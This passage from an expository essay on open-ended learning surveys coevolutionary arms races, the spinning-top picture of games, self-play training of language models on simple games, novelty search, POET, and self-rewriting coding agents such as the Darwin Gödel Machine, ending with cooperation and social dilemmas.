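3. Blue switches to paper, so Red switches to scissors.
4. Blue goes back to rock, and the sequence starts again.

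Each switch turns a certain loss into a certain win, so a graph of each player's results just after it switches would show constant success, although neither player ends up better than it started. The players also lose earlier abilities. After Red switches from paper to rock, it can no longer beat the rock player it used to beat, and nothing in its current games rewards it for keeping that ability.

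Simione and Nolfi saw such a failure in simulated robots. They evolved 80 predators to touch prey as quickly as possible and 80 prey to avoid them. Under ordinary coevolution, where each robot's score depended on its current opponents, both sides were still changing after 150,000 generations but had made no measurable lasting progress. Late predators did no better against early prey than against prey from their own generation, and they were no better than early predators at catching the final prey. The same was broadly true of the prey.

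Two populations can also stop changing while both are still bad at the game, which researchers call a mediocre stable state. Neither side changes because no small change to its strategy would help while the other side stays the same. Two chess players who both avoid every exchange of pieces and are content with draws might be in such a state. Pagie and Mitchell, in *A comparison of evolutionary and coevolutionary search*, list these states and endless oscillation among the known causes of failure in coevolution.

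Pagie and Mitchell's own experiment shows how much can depend on the details. They set out to evolve a rule for a row of 149 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, the rule gives each cell a new value based on its current value and those of the three neighbours on either side. The row should end up all 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and all 0s otherwise. There are 2¹⁴⁹ possible starting rows, so a program can test each rule on only a few of them. Pagie and Mitchell let the test rows evolve as opponents, which gained fitness when a rule classified them incorrectly.

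In earlier experiments of this kind, the two sides tended to oscillate. Rules that always answered "0" did well against rows that were mostly 0s, until rows that were mostly 1s took over. Rules that always answered "1" then replaced the earlier rules, and the rows changed back. The rows can also become so evenly balanced between 0s and 1s that no rule can make progress. Pagie and Mitchell countered both problems. They placed the rules and rows on a grid where each interacted only with its neighbours, so different types could persist in different places. They also gave each row that a rule misjudged a score equal to the distance between the row's share of 1s and one half, so the easiest rows scored highest when misjudged.

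With these changes, 86 of 100 runs found a rule of the most sophisticated known type. When the program drew new test rows at random in every generation, only 2 of 100 did. Many rules in both versions used a shortcut, looking for a long unbroken block of 1s or 0s and letting it spread. Random rows seldom exposed its weakness. The evolved rows developed misleading blocks, such as a block of 1s in a row that was mostly 0s, which made the shortcut fail. This is strong evidence that opponents can find weaknesses that random problems miss. It also shows that an opponent may need a handicap to help the rules improve.

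### The spinning top

Rock-paper-scissors consists entirely of cycles, but most games that people enjoy also reward skill. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) picture this combination as a shape. They arrange every possible strategy for a game by strength, with the best at the top, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in circles. They argue that games such as Go and the real-time war video game StarCraft II are narrow at the bottom, very wide in the middle and narrow again at the top, like a spinning top. Few strategies are good enough to be near the top or bad enough to lose to everything, and a vast number are mediocre.

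"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that cycles among strategies of middling skill can be enormous. If each player can pass n bits of information to the other through its early moves while either side can still win, then one can construct 2ⁿ strategies (rounded down) that use those moves to announce an identifying number. Each pair then looks up in a table which of the two should win, and plays to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one cycle through all the strategies. Noughts and crosses allows about 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. In Go, each player can send about 1,000 bits by placing stones on its own half of the board, so the game contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No person would play like this, but the construction shows that a learner could keep beating its latest opponent, without getting stronger, for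 longer than any computer could run.

The picture also suggests that a learner can avoid cycling if it has to beat a set of opponents that covers all the styles at its present level, because it can do so only by getting stronger. Czarnecki and colleagues tested this with about 1,000 strategies for each of several real games. They started with a population of the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but in almost every game, populations above a critical size reached the best strategies.

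This test is demanding because the program always chose the least helpful improvement it could find. The result also depends on the game. A single opponent was enough in an artificial game with no cycles, but no population size prevented cycling in another that had cycles at every level. The spinning top may also explain why AlphaZero managed without a varied population. Its search ruled out most weak strategies, so it could start higher up, where the top is narrower.

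### Where a fixed game ends

The narrow tip is good for stability but bad for open-ended growth. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose that such a game has finitely many strategies, and let A be the table of payoffs to the first player. The first player chooses strategies with probabilities x and the second with probabilities y, so the first player's average payoff is xᵀAy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

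maxₓ minᵧ xᵀAy = minᵧ maxₓ xᵀAy = v.

The number v is the value of the game. The first player has a strategy, called the minimax solution, that guarantees an average payoff of at least v whatever the opponent does, and the second player can keep that average from exceeding v.

In rock-paper-scissors, v is zero, and the solution is to play each move one third of the time. Against any move, this wins a third of the games, loses a third and draws a third, so no opponent, however clever, can make this player do worse than break even on average. Once both players have reached the solution, neither can gain by changing, so the arms race ends.

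A player that has reached a game's equilibrium may still have things to learn. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win every game. This is one reason Simione and Nolfi measure performance against all possible opponents instead of looking for an equilibrium. But playing against a rival that has also reached the equilibrium gives a player no reason to learn how to exploit weaker opponents.

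Chess and Go are much too large to solve by working backwards from every possible final position, so self-play in these games can continue for a long time. It still has a built-in stopping point, the game's solution, and new experience may run low well before that. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues expect arms races alone to stop producing innovation because, as players in a two-player zero-sum game improve, the useful strategies shrink to a small set and the players' experience becomes repetitive. The argument is convincing for a game with fixed rules, but it doesn't rule out continued innovation through a steady supply of new zero-sum games.

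### Keeping old opponents

The simplest remedy for forgetting is to keep training against past opponents. In fictitious play, a learner looks for the best response to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. A rock-paper-scissors player using this method still switches moves, but less often as the history grows, and its overall share of each move approaches one third.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), from MIT and Sakana AI, tried a related method in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The goal is to be the last warrior running, usually by making the others execute an instruction that crashes them. In each round, a language model wrote new warriors and modified existing ones, and a search program looked for one that did well in a battle with all the earlier champions. The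 warriors still running at each moment split a fixed reward, so a warrior gained by lasting longer and by eliminating others.

Training against one fixed opponent produced specialists. The researchers evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written programs. Together these warriors beat or drew with 96.3 per cent of the programs, but a single warrior managed only 27.9 per cent on average. When the search continued for many rounds against its own earlier champions, the warriors became steadily better against human-written programs they had never faced, and one beat 80 per cent.

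Kumar and colleagues measured cycling by counting the sets of three champions in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. There were 77 per cent fewer of these cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions instead of only the latest. But warriors trained only against the latest champion still improved against unfamiliar human-written programs, so some cycling is compatible with progress.

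The warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. One reason is that the method gives each new champion a smaller share of the opposition in the following round, from half for the second champion to a hundredth for the hundredth, so each one changes the problem less. Separate runs also slowly converged on similar behaviour. These results look more like convergence on a good general strategy for Core War than unlimited growth.

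The program keeps a warrior's code even if the warrior crashes in battle, and uses it in later rounds. Old champions can prevent forgetting only because they are kept after they lose. Zaman's parasites had a similar effect because they continued to compute functions that most hosts had abandoned. In both cases, progress could last only if the losers, or the means of beating them, persisted. This counts against the idea that capability growth needs elimination, even where it benefits from rivals.

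An archive also has a weakness, because its members may resemble one another. Simione and Nolfi cite an earlier experiment in which robots trained against every past champion got better at beating those champions but were less effective overall than robots trained without an archive. Their own method keeps some current opponents out of training. Ten robots evolve against ten varied opponents for 100 generations. The program then tests the old and new robots against all 80 opponents and keeps the best 80, which removes robots that have improved only against the opponents they trained with. Predators kept making general progress for about 80,000 generations and prey for about 120,000. This was far better than ordinary coevolution, but measurable progress still stopped before the experiment ended.

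A league goes further by training different opponents for different purposes. DeepMind used one to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program. It trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main players, which then had to learn to defend against their attacks. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to cover the wide part of the spinning top. AlphaStar rivalled champion players.

In a card game, the choice of opponents also affected what the learner became good at. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compares several league recipes, one of which reserved at least half of all training games for fixed outside opponents. Agents trained with this recipe did best against language models, a random player and a player that followed simple rules, but ranked only about 18th out of 20 on average in the playoff. Agents trained with the same recipe but without the guaranteed share of outside games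 did worst of all against the language models. Training mainly against the league can favour skill at beating other league members over skill at the game in general.

### Reasoning from simple games

Language models have given arms races a new use, because skills learned in a game may carry over to other subjects. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a poker game with three cards, and a simple negotiation over resources. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and the only reward was the result of the game. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, that contained no games.

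The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7 per cent. The researchers found the same reasoning habits, such as working through a problem case by case, in the games and in the mathematics. Models that had already received more training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a model already trained on reasoning gained 1.4. Some of the larger improvements may therefore have come from bringing out abilities the base models already had.

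Fixed opponents did not work as well. Training collapsed when the learner played against an opponent that moved at random. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a fixed Google model, the learner won none of its games at step 16, 37.5 per cent at step 128 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. Its benchmark scores improved at first and then levelled off, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the learner finding ways to exploit that particular opponent. In self-play, the learner won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier, and its reasoning improved more.

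The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of skill. To correct for such advantages in self-play, the researchers kept a separate average result for each game and role, and measured each result against the matching average. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its benchmark scores fell.

The experiment provides good evidence for training against an opponent that improves with the learner. It does not show that the opponent has to be a rival, because all of its games were zero-sum and none of the alternatives adjusted the difficulty without competing. Training in which one copy of a model sets problems for another comes closer to adjusting difficulty without competition, though *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that this training can also stall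 early. The experiment's three games also could not support growth for long. Noughts and crosses is a draw with correct play, and mathematicians solved the three-card poker game in 1950.

### Adding new games

If a system runs out of things to learn from each game, it can continue by moving on to new ones. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the creation of new games. One language model writes the rules of a two-player zero-sum game, and another turns them into code. Both work within three templates based on the three SPIRAL games, and the templates' fixed code handles the rewards and hidden information. A model from a different family then codes its own version from the same rules. The system rejects duplicates and any game whose two versions ever give different winners. This produced 26 new games, and changing their rules, their size and how they are written out brought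 the total to 336 variants.

Training had two stages. A model first imitated a larger one, Qwen3-32B, that had played the games against itself. It then improved through its own self-play. The table gives average scores, in per cent, on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
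| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model's reasoning. Competition against a copy added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Imitation also doesn't require competitive material. When the same teacher provided an equal amount of reasoning about ordinary puzzles and mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8, close to the 62.5 it reached with the new games. Mistral-Nemo scored 5.8 points higher with the ordinary problems than with the games.

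More variety did improve scores. With the amount of training data held constant, the average score for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with 4 families of games to 63.5 with 23. Adding more games played within the same 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000 examples. Both results come from the imitation stage, so they are evidence that varied problems help, but not that rivalry does. The variety also came from a model that designed the games, not from the players. That model didn't play the games and gained nothing when a player lost, and every game it designed had to fit one of three templates that people had supplied.

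## Search that keeps variants without making them compete

Variety helped the GAMESMITH models even before self-play, and some search methods reward variety directly. Others let a variant reproduce if it meets a fixed standard, or store variants that perform badly in case they prove useful later. All of these methods leave out some of the pressures organisms face in nature, though usually fewer than it first appears.

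### Novelty search

Suppose a program is evolving robots to reach a goal in a maze, and it scores each robot by how close to the goal it stops. If a dead end runs right beside the goal, robots that get stuck there score higher than robots on the correct route, which leads away from the goal at first. The program then selects for getting stuck. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such problems deceptive and propose ignoring the goal altogether. Their method, novelty search, rewards robots for doing something new:

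1. The program runs each robot and records its behaviour, which in the maze means the point where it stops.
2. It compares this behaviour with the rest of the current population and with an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. It calculates the robot's novelty, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), which is the average distance to the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ.
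4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the behaviour joins the archive.
5. The robots with the highest novelty reproduce, with random changes.

In the maze, dist is the square of the distance between two stopping points. Suppose k is 3. If a robot stops in the crowded dead end, 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. If a robot stops in an empty corridor, 10, 11 and 13 units from its nearest neighbours, its novelty is 130, even if it is further from the goal.

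Lehman and Stanley tried this in two mazes, with 40 runs of up to 250,000 trials for each method. In the easier maze, novelty search and selection for closeness to the goal both succeeded every time, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs. Selection for closeness succeeded in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which succeeded in 4. Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

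Novelty search removes the objective but still ranks the robots, and those with low novelty lose their places in the population. The robots also still compete with each other, because each one's score depends on where the others stop. Reaching a corner of the maze earns a robot less once others have reached it, much as a patch of food is worth less when it is crowded in Leibo's clam game. The maze results are therefore good evidence that selection doesn't have to favour performance at the task, but they don't show that a search can do without competitive pressure.

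### A standard instead of a ranking

A minimal criterion, such as Chromaria's rule that creatures must plant themselves on matching colours, also removes the ranking. Soros and Stanley left fitness out of their conditions for open-ended evolution because nobody can know in advance which discoveries will lead to others. Judging individuals against one another might therefore close off a promising path.

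The results depend heavily on the level of the criterion. Soros, Cheney and Stanley, in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, varied how closely a creature's colours had to match the ground and ran each world for 350,000 reproductions. In a control version, every creature reproduced whatever it did. To measure variety, they divided the range of possible colourings into 216 groups:

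| Required match | Runs | Colour groups reached during a run | Average number of separate colour clusters at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.34 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.24 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.59 |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.16 |

Creatures in the control version gradually lost the ability to plant, although that version looks best in the table. Many just ran into walls, and eventually the world stopped changing. In the versions with a criterion, the share of creatures that planted successfully roughly doubled during the runs. The 75 per cent criterion produced the widest range of behaviour. The strictest criterion kept creatures close to their ancestor's colours, even though many met it. A filter can therefore narrow a search without excluding most of the population.

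In 2017 Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley introduced minimal criterion coevolution, which applies minimal criteria to problems and solvers together. One population consists of mazes and the other of neural networks that steer robots through them. A network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it. When a population is full, its oldest members are removed. The mazes became more complex over time, and the networks kept solving them.

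This arrangement comes close to providing a source of problems that develops with the learner but gains nothing from defeating it, which the experiments with parasites and hide-and-seek lacked. An impossible maze leaves no offspring, so the mazes don't need a handicap like the one Pagie and Mitchell gave their test rows. But Brant and Stanley did not compare their mazes with a version that rewarded mazes for defeating the networks. Each network also had to solve only one maze, so the population could cover more and more mazes without any single network getting better at navigating mazes in general. In a later version, Brant and Stanley limited how many networks could qualify by solving the same maze. This kept the population varied, but it did so by making mazes a scarce resource.

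### Moving solutions between problems

POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, also develops problems alongside solvers, but it trains each solver to do as well as possible. Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2019. Its solvers are neural networks that control a simulated two-legged walker, and its problems are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground. POET starts with one walker on easy ground and repeats four operations:

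1. It trains each walker on its own course.
2. It copies courses on which the walkers are doing well enough and changes the copies slightly.
3. It rejects copies that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers. From the rest, it adds those that differ most from earlier courses, and it retires the oldest courses when there are too many.
4. It tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident walker, a copy of the visitor takes its place.

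These transfers let a walker benefit from skills it would never have learned on its own course. In one case, a walker on flat ground had learned to move on one knee. A copy went to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When the upright walker came back to the flat course, it did better than the kneeling one and replaced it.

Training a new walker directly on the hardest courses POET had produced did not work, and neither did training it on a planned series of courses that led straight from flat ground to the hardest ones. The linked task niches in the Z80 soup showed the same pattern.

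The walkers in POET compete with each other but not with the courses, since a course gains nothing when a walker falls over. Only one walker can hold each course, and the better one takes it. But a walker needs to be best on only one course to keep its place, so a specialist survives even if it would do badly everywhere else.

### Evolvability without adaptation

Chromaria and POET still select for doing something well. *Evolvability Is Inevitable* (Lehman and Stanley, 2013) tested whether evolvability could increase without this kind of selection. The paper defines evolvability as an organism's capacity to produce heritable variation in form or behaviour, which is different from its ability to do tasks.

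In the simplest model, each organism occupies a square on a grid, which represents its niche. Its evolvability is the probability that it moves to a neighbouring square in each generation. This starts at 0.05 and occasionally shifts up or down by a small random amount. In one version, a fixed population of 40,000 organisms changed only by chance for 3,000 generations. Their average evolvability stayed the same, but the more evolvable organisms had spread further from the starting square. Averaging by square instead of by organism would therefore give the false impression that evolvability had risen.

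In another version, the population started with a single organism, and every organism had two offspring. Each square held at most five organisms, and the program discarded any more that arrived. The average for the whole population did rise. A line of descent in a full square can't grow, but an organism that reaches an empty one can leave two descendants there and then four. The more often organisms move, the more empty squares they find, so their descendants come to make up more of the population. The result was similar for evolved maze robots, whose niches were the places where they stopped.

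No organism in this model is better adapted to its square than any other, and organisms are removed from crowded squares at random. The result still depends on scarcity, because without the limit of five, every organism would have the same number of surviving offspring wherever it went, and moving would bring no advantage. Lehman and Stanley also say they would not expect evolvability to rise if all the squares were full from the start. The mechanism therefore needs a continuing supply of new niches, and the model doesn't explain where they would come from once the grid is full.

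The grid model shows that evolvability can rise without any advantage in adaptation, but two experiments show that pressure to adapt can also select for it. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) found that self-copying programs in changing environments became more evolvable in two ways. Some evolved so that mutations readily returned them to forms suited to earlier conditions, while higher mutation rates helped programs adapt to entirely new conditions. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment by Barnett and colleagues (2025) that forced bacteria to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a highly mutable stretch of DNA that worked like a switch between the two states.

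### Archives of programs that rewrite themselves

Keeping weak variants is most useful when a single bad change can ruin a line of descent, as it can when a program edits its own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would change its code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

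The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the code that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks a parent from its archive of agents, and another model analyzes one of the parent's failures and suggests an improvement. The parent then makes that change in a copy of its own code. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it performs worse than its parent, and discards it otherwise.

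The probability of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the fraction of test problems it solves and n is the number of working offspring it already has. Take an agent that solves half the problems and has four working offspring. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30 per cent but has no offspring has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

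Zhang and colleagues compared this system with several simplified ones over 80 rounds. They used two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the best agent:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
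| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Archive, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Archive, but the starting agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, and the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version without an archive did very badly, but it also had no preference for good agents, since it built on the latest one even after a harmful change. The version that kept the archive but always built on the best agent is a fairer test of ranking. It finished about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench and 8 points lower on Polyglot. The line of descent that led to the best SWE-bench agent included two agents that scored lower than their parents. The exact score gaps between versions are uncertain because the experiments were expensive and few were repeated. One full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues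 report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, which they ran three times.

The archive removes most elimination, but agents still compete to become parents. Each agent's chance of being chosen depends on the weights of all the others, and a higher score raises it. Weak survival pressure also remains, because agents that can no longer edit code are discarded. About half of the agents that the full system generated on SWE-bench could still edit code.

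### What later systems do with the archive

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the system so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that proposes improvements. Its median scores over five runs were 0.710 for predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and 0.372 for designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. When each new agent replaced the previous one, the medians were 0.0 and 0.116.

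The zero makes the difference look larger than it is, because the starting agent also scored zero on paper review, only because its answers weren't in the required format. Some runs without an archive did much better than the median. Zhang and colleagues also say their results, which come from fixed sets of tasks and unchanging language models, do not establish unbounded improvement.

Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by both their own results and those of their descendants. A mediocre agent can therefore be chosen more often if its descendants are promising. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps this rule but makes more use of the archive. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed attempt at a time. Here, an agent can also compare its attempts at different problems, or compare its attempt at a problem with that of an agent from another line of descent.

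With the same number of tests, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score on 60 Polyglot problems from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9. Without the comparisons between lines of descent, the Mendel Gödel Machine reached only 74.6. The agent it evolved on Polyglot also improved on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel agent fell to 13.3. Liu and colleagues had the budget for only a few independent runs, so the size of the advantage may change with more runs. Still, their method shows another benefit of keeping weaker agents, which is that an agent's record can help a competitor improve even if the agent never becomes a parent again.

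*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) evolves its evaluators alongside the agents they score, though the scoring rule stays fixed within each stage of the search. This brings coevolution back to archive-based search, with an evaluator in place of an opponent. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), a reviewer agent gives extra feedback on each Polyglot problem before the full test. The Red Queen system did better than its baseline on both of its coding benchmarks, and it also improved at writing papers and proofs, which a fixed benchmark can't score directly.

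All of these systems change the code around a language model but not the model itself, so some of the gains come from using the model's existing abilities better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit what the Darwin Gödel Machine can achieve.

### How a filter for usefulness comes back

There are usually many more ways to be new than to be useful, so a search that rewards only novelty could drift through pointless variations. This happened when Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall from their harder maze. Robots could then score highly for novelty by wandering in slightly different directions across the empty space outside. Novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. Selection for closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2.

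Lehman and Stanley reply that the world often limits pointless variety. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways, and once it has tried them, it has to stay upright to do anything new. Their method also starts with small neural networks and gradually adds to them, so it tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones. This is a good defence of novelty search in a closed maze or for a robot with few possible movements, but not where the world allows endless trivial differences, as the open maze did.

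As a remedy, they proposed in 2010 to combine novelty search with a minimal criterion, such as staying inside the maze. In doing so they conceded much of the objection, since the criterion is a filter for usefulness. Even ordinary novelty search contains such a filter, because somebody has to decide which differences count. In the maze, two robots that stop at the same point count as identical, even if they took very different routes. The curiosity bonus in the hide-and-seek experiments depended on the same kind of choice.

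The objection therefore succeeds against the idea that variety is enough. It doesn't show that the filter has to involve rivals, or that it has to eliminate everything except the best. The methods differ in which pressures they keep:

| Method | What the filter favours | Ranking and rivals | Elimination | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Behaviour unlike that of others | Yes, for novelty | Less novel variants | Places in the population |
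| Chromaria | Planting on matching colours | No ranking; creatures can cover one another's colours | Creatures that fail to plant; the oldest parents | Places among the parents |
| Mazes and solvers | Solving a maze, or being solvable | No | Variants that fail; the oldest | Places in each population |
| POET | Good walkers; new courses of suitable difficulty | Yes, within each course and among new courses | Walkers that lose their place; the oldest courses | Courses |
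| Grid with limited niches | Nothing directly | No | Random, in full squares | Room in each square |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Working code and high scores | Yes, for the chance to be a parent | Only agents that can no longer edit code | Attempts at improvement |

All of these methods keep the pressure of scarcity, if only because computers have limited memory and time. Chromaria and the evolving mazes are the best evidence that growth doesn't need rivalry, and the Darwin Gödel Machine is the best evidence that it doesn't require deleting weak variants. A single system without either pressure would be a stronger test of whether growth needs them.

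Keeping all the natural pressures doesn't guarantee continued novelty either. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) studied a world in which agents eat one another, run out of energy and die of old age. It compared this world with a "shadow" version in which births and deaths affected traits at random. Natural selection did not keep producing new traits that lasted longer than chance would explain in any of the 20 runs, each two million steps long. Predation and death were therefore not enough to pass this test, though the researchers judged the graphs by eye and looked only at individual traits, so they may have missed new combinations of traits.

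An archive also can't supply new problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine never chooses an agent with a perfect score as a parent, so if every agent in the archive solved the whole benchmark, the search would have to stop.

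## Where new problems come from when agents cooperate

A team working on a fixed benchmark also has to stop once it has solved every problem, and it may get stuck long before that. The simplest case is a common-payoff game, in which all players receive the same reward. Suppose two players each choose A or B without consulting each other, and both then receive the number of points in the table:

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
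|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0 | 2 |

A pair that has learned to choose A scores 1. If either player switches alone, the score drops to 0, so training that keeps only improvements leaves the pair at A, although both players would score 2 at B. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) gives a similar example and shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. Even if the 2 in the table were 1,000, a player who switched from A alone would still lower the score to 0.

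Players who learn in small steps can still get stuck on A. If both players choose B with probability p, their average score is (1 − p)² + 2p² = 1 − 2p + 3p², which is lowest at p = 1/3. Small improvements therefore lead a pair that starts below 1/3 to A and a pair that starts above it to B. Larger steps help only if both players take them together. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves that in a symmetric common-payoff game, if players share a strategy that they can't improve by small changes, no player can gain by switching alone to any other strategy.

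Improvement in any fixed common-payoff game must eventually stop, because each improving step raises the agents' shared reward, which has an upper limit. If the reward starts at u₀, can never exceed u*, and rises by at least ε at each step, there can be at most (u* − u₀)/ε steps. In rock-paper-scissors, players can keep changing strategy forever because one player's gain is the other's loss, so no single number rises with every change.

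This argument applies equally to a lone learner, and it leaves open how soon improvement ends. Improvement also ends in zero-sum games with fixed rules. Along the way, though, a player in a zero-sum game keeps earning rewards for exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, which brings both players into new situations, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Two cooperators that have found one workable routine have no incentive to try another.

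A cooperating group can keep learning only if the game it plays changes. The game could change because solving one conflict of interest creates another, because partners or surroundings vary, or because cooperating parts merge into larger units.

### Who pays for enforcement

Suppose ten herders share a pasture. An extra cow earns its owner 1 unit but does 3 units of damage to the grass, split equally among the herders. The owner gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so every herder adds a cow, and each ends up with 1 − (10 × 0.3) = −2. This is a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is individually best and the group ends up worse off.

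A rule against extra cows would solve the problem, but someone has to enforce it. Suppose a herder gives up 0.5 units to keep watch and prevents one extra cow. This saves the group 3 units, but the watcher's share is only 0.3 units. Each herder would therefore prefer someone else to keep watch, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. The herders could hire a guard, but then they would have to supervise the guard.

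Leibo and colleagues believe that social dilemmas generally have this "no-free-lunch" property, where resolving one creates another elsewhere. Groups would then face a series of problems of growing scope even without an outside enemy. A 2018 experiment led by Edward Hughes provides some evidence for the first step. Some learning agents began to punish others that took too much from a shared resource, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

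Several models suggest that the series can end early, and Leibo and colleagues reply to three of them:

- Punishment may cost much less than cooperation. They accept this where it is easy to spot offenders, as on farmland, but not where monitoring is expensive.
- Large numbers of people may punish together, so that nobody bears much of the cost. They reply that coordinating so many people has a cost of its own.
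- People who cheat in one activity may lose their reputation in others. They reply that this gives cheats a reason to inflate their reputations, so the group has to protect its sources of information.

These replies show that enforcement usually costs something, but the supply of new problems is endless only if those costs stay large enough to be worth reducing. If guarding the pasture costs a tenth of what it saves, and supervising the guard costs a tenth of that, the herders can soon ignore further levels of supervision. Each new dilemma must also require a new ability. Deciding who pays the guard and deciding who pays the guard's supervisor are similar problems, and the same rota might solve both.

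Leibo and colleagues list formalizing the no-free-lunch property as an open question. They suggest that an exceptionally long cultural memory kept humans from repeating the same cycles, much as an archive of past solutions would.

Their argument also depends on some conflict. Individuals gain from free riding only when their interests differ, so players in a common-payoff game would never face this problem. One of the feedback loops they describe even involves elimination. Small early societies sometimes executed aggressive members, which over generations may have made people more tolerant, improved communication and made institutions easier to enforce. Social dilemmas may well keep producing problems for groups that cooperate, but they don't show that growth is possible without conflict of interest.

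### New settings in place of new rivals

A more direct remedy is to keep changing the setting in which agents cooperate. Jha and colleagues first tried this in a simple game. Two agents start on opposite sides of a grid with two green squares. They lose 1 point per step and earn 3 points for each step they spend on different green squares.

Agents that train together on one fixed layout soon settle on a convention, such as red going up to one green square and blue going down to the other. If one of them is paired with an agent from another training run that learned the opposite convention, both go to the same square. Training with a varied population of partners helps an agent adapt to either convention, but the agent still fails if the green squares move.

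In Jha and colleagues' Cross-Environment Cooperation, each agent trains only with a copy of itself, but the starting positions and green squares change in every game. The agents never trained on the original layout, and when tested on it with unfamiliar partners, they scored 0.931. A score of 1 would mean earning the full 2 points on each of 100 steps. A perfect player would score 0.955, or 191 points out of 200, because it would lose 3 points on the way to its square and then earn 2 points a step for 97 steps.

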